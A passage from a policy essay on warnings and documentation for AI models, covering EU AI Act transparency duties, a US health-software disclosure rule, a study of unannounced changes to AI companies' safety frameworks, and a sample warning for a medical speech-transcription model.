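The last row is the most important for warnings. A developer could complete the form without disclosing any test results. Even the field on uses can be filled in with either intended or restricted uses, so developers can list the intended uses and leave out the restrictions. The answer should match what the developer has already put in its instructions, terms or sales material, so a company that advertises a model as "built for busy clinics" could repeat that claim here.

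The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) lets downstream developers ask a model's developer for any further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The model's developer should normally answer within 14 days, though it may protect trade secrets. It must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after releasing the model, which would help an investigator trace when a warning disappeared.

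A downstream developer can use the right to ask without knowing what might be wrong with a model. It could ask every supplier which conditions make the model fail more often and which uses nobody has tested. Without routine questions like these, the right is useful only to somebody who already suspects a problem, as with the doctors who could have asked drug companies for more detail.

The duties don't apply to most models under free and open-source licences, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They are also limited to general-purpose models, so a model that only transcribes speech may fall outside them.

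The second duty comes much closer to requiring a proper warning. Under *Article 13* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, the instructions for a high-risk system must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the accuracy the seller measured and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and describe how people should oversee the system.

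If the speech model's software counted as high-risk, the seller would have to tell the clinic about long pauses. It is less clear whether the seller would also have to mention drug doses. Article 13 doesn't list untested uses among the required contents of instructions, but a seller could easily foresee that a doctor might dictate a dose.

The two duties are also poorly coordinated. To write good instructions, a company needs to know about a model's failures, but the form doesn't require its supplier to report them. The company has to ask the supplier or run its own tests.

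The duties also take effect at different times. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. A developer that follows the code is not legally presumed to comply with the Act. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

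Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. So companies have to prepare for the duty without an agreed standard for meeting it.

### The American rule on health software

The United States introduced a narrower duty sooner. In 2023 the Biden administration required developers of certified health software to provide "source attributes" for tools that make predictions, including AI. Source attributes are facts about a tool, such as its purpose, how its developer tested it and where people should not use it. Healthcare Dive reports that the requirement took effect at the start of 2025. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirement covers tools supplied as part of certified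 software, so a clinic that buys a separate AI product may not benefit.

ONC, the government office in charge of the programme, soon proposed dropping the requirement. Its fact sheet on the proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, said the rule would "fully remove" what it called the AI model card requirements. ONC published the proposal on 29 December 2025, within a year of the requirement taking effect, and accepted comments until 27 February 2026.

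ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* has since replaced the proposal. Agencies can change a proposed rule after reading the comments, so a hospital should check the final list of criteria before it counts on receiving this information or assumes that the duty to provide it has ended.

According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, one of ONC's reasons for the proposal was a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Studies of AI documentation have measured what readers understand and like rather than effects on patients. But less than a year was a short time to demonstrate a benefit. Hospitals could have compared departments that used the information with departments that didn't, which would have given ONC evidence either way.

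### Changes that companies don't announce

A reader who studied a document last year may be relying on a sentence that the company has since deleted. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens in safety frameworks, the documents in which the companies that build the most powerful models explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release.

Zhu, a researcher at Oxford, compared successive versions of twelve companies' frameworks. He traced 710 commitments, such as a promise to run a certain test. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, what would trigger it or how binding it was. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

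Companies had published an account for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That this commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only that commitments of this kind had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's stricter measure counts the last two rows as silent, which total 64%. The more lenient measure counts only the last row. The middle row resembles the product manager's "accuracy may dip" because readers learn that something has happened but not what. Longer accounts didn't clearly help, but accounts that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer of them out.

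By the strict measure, companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind once defined a danger level partly as research progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no number. The announcement described the company's danger levels as "sharpened". Without the number, outsiders will find it much harder to argue that a model has reached that level.

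Zhu doesn't accuse companies of hiding these changes. People who write an announcement may be more interested in what they have added, but the effect on readers is the same. Some changes weren't announced at all. Companies altered the text of nine files without giving them new version labels, and two of those alterations were material.

The simplest remedy is a redline, a copy of the document with every change marked. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which Zhu found 86 material changes. He checked one redlined revision in full. The redline marked all five material changes, but the written summaries published with it did not identify two of them. But a redline doesn't show which changes matter, and a reader may have to look through hundreds of corrected commas to find them.

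Existing laws don't require companies to itemize changes to their safety frameworks. California gives large developers 30 days to publish a materially changed framework with a justification, and the EU code asks for a changelog explaining how and why the document changed. A company can meet both duties with a general explanation. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

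The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Coders also disagreed about which changes a company had announced and which it had only hinted at. Counting by document section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate from 64% to 49%. The finding that companies announce weakenings less often is more certain, since it held in seven of the eight revisions.

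Zhu left out model cards and system cards, so the study doesn't measure how often their warnings change. A program could check the cards on Hugging Face for changes, since earlier versions usually remain available there. The website could also alert people who had downloaded a model when the limitations section of its card changed.

### The speech-model warning, rewritten

The original test report was clear, but it didn't give a version or a date, and nobody was responsible for acting on it. A revised warning might read:

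> Do not use this model to take down prescriptions. We have not tested it on drug doses, and it may write down a dose that nobody said. Dose dictation stays switched off until the head of testing approves it in writing. The model also sometimes adds fluent sentences that nobody spoke. It did this in 40 of 1,000 segments with a pause of three seconds or more (4%), and in 60 of 9,000 segments without one (0.7%). Before you sign a note, play back the audio around each long pause. We tested version 1.3 on 2 November 2026. The head of testing will review this warning by 1 February 2027 and before any new version. It remains in force until a newer warning replaces it.

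Some parts of this warning have much better evidence behind them than others:

| Part | Best evidence for including it |
| --- | --- |
| Measured rates, with and without a pause | Randomised trials of drug facts boxes, which also compared two percentages |
| Why the untested use matters | A randomised trial in which such explanations changed people's choices of drug |
| Switching the feature off | Cases such as cisapride and Amazon's threshold, but no trial |
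| The condition that makes failure more likely | Cases such as the GM ignition switch, but no trial |
| A named owner | The unanswered memos before Three Mile Island, but no trial |
| Version and date | Zhu's evidence that documents change unannounced, but no test of this remedy |

Even the first two rows depend on trials about choosing medicines, not software. The instruction to play back the audio also works only if the clinic keeps the recording, and Nabla's customers usually don't.

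The last sentence of the warning keeps it from lapsing automatically. Brundage and colleagues proposed that audit findings should lapse when the conditions behind them change. That makes sense for reassuring findings, but if a warning lapsed this way, the clinic would have no instruction just when the developer had released an untested version.

### Cost, box-ticking and legal caution

Good documentation takes time. At IBM, the people who wrote the two completed FactSheets spent 39 hours on one and 33 on the other, not counting the time of the readers they consulted. A company selling to hospitals can easily spare that time. But Hugging Face had 1.86 million models when Laufer and colleagues studied it, and at 33 hours each, documenting them all would take more than 60 million hours. A student who uploads an experiment can't be expected to spend 33 hours documenting it. A short statement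 of what the model is for and what nobody has tested would be a reasonable minimum, with fuller documents for models that companies sell for risky uses.

Some of the work gets easier with practice. The IBM group reused its first template for the other three models, although the models performed very different tasks. Software could also fill in facts such as the model version and the test date.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. The safety card by Chae and colleagues has yes and no boxes for whether the developer evaluated the model "on medical harm scenarios". A developer whose model failed every scenario could truthfully tick yes. The card has other fields for results, but a busy reader may see only the tick. A simple rule would be to require a number or an example of a failure beside each tick.

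Chae and colleagues acknowledge that required disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to help consumers, but argue that model cards are for people with more technical skill. Crisan's interviews weaken that argument, because almost half of the analysts she interviewed couldn't tell what a model did from its standard card, even though they used AI models at work.

Lawyers may still prefer vague wording for fear of lawsuits. To reassure them, Chae's card states at the top that it is not a guarantee of safe use. This disclaimer may keep buyers from treating a test score as a promise, but a lawyer could still delete an embarrassing number. EU law offers stronger protection by requiring regulators to keep the information they receive confidential, but the companies and clinics that have to act on a warning also need that information.

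A duty to disclose known problems can discourage testing, because a company that doesn't look for problems has fewer to disclose. Article 13 limits this incentive by covering foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones. For example, a seller of medical transcription software would struggle to convince a court that a patient falling silent was unforeseeable.
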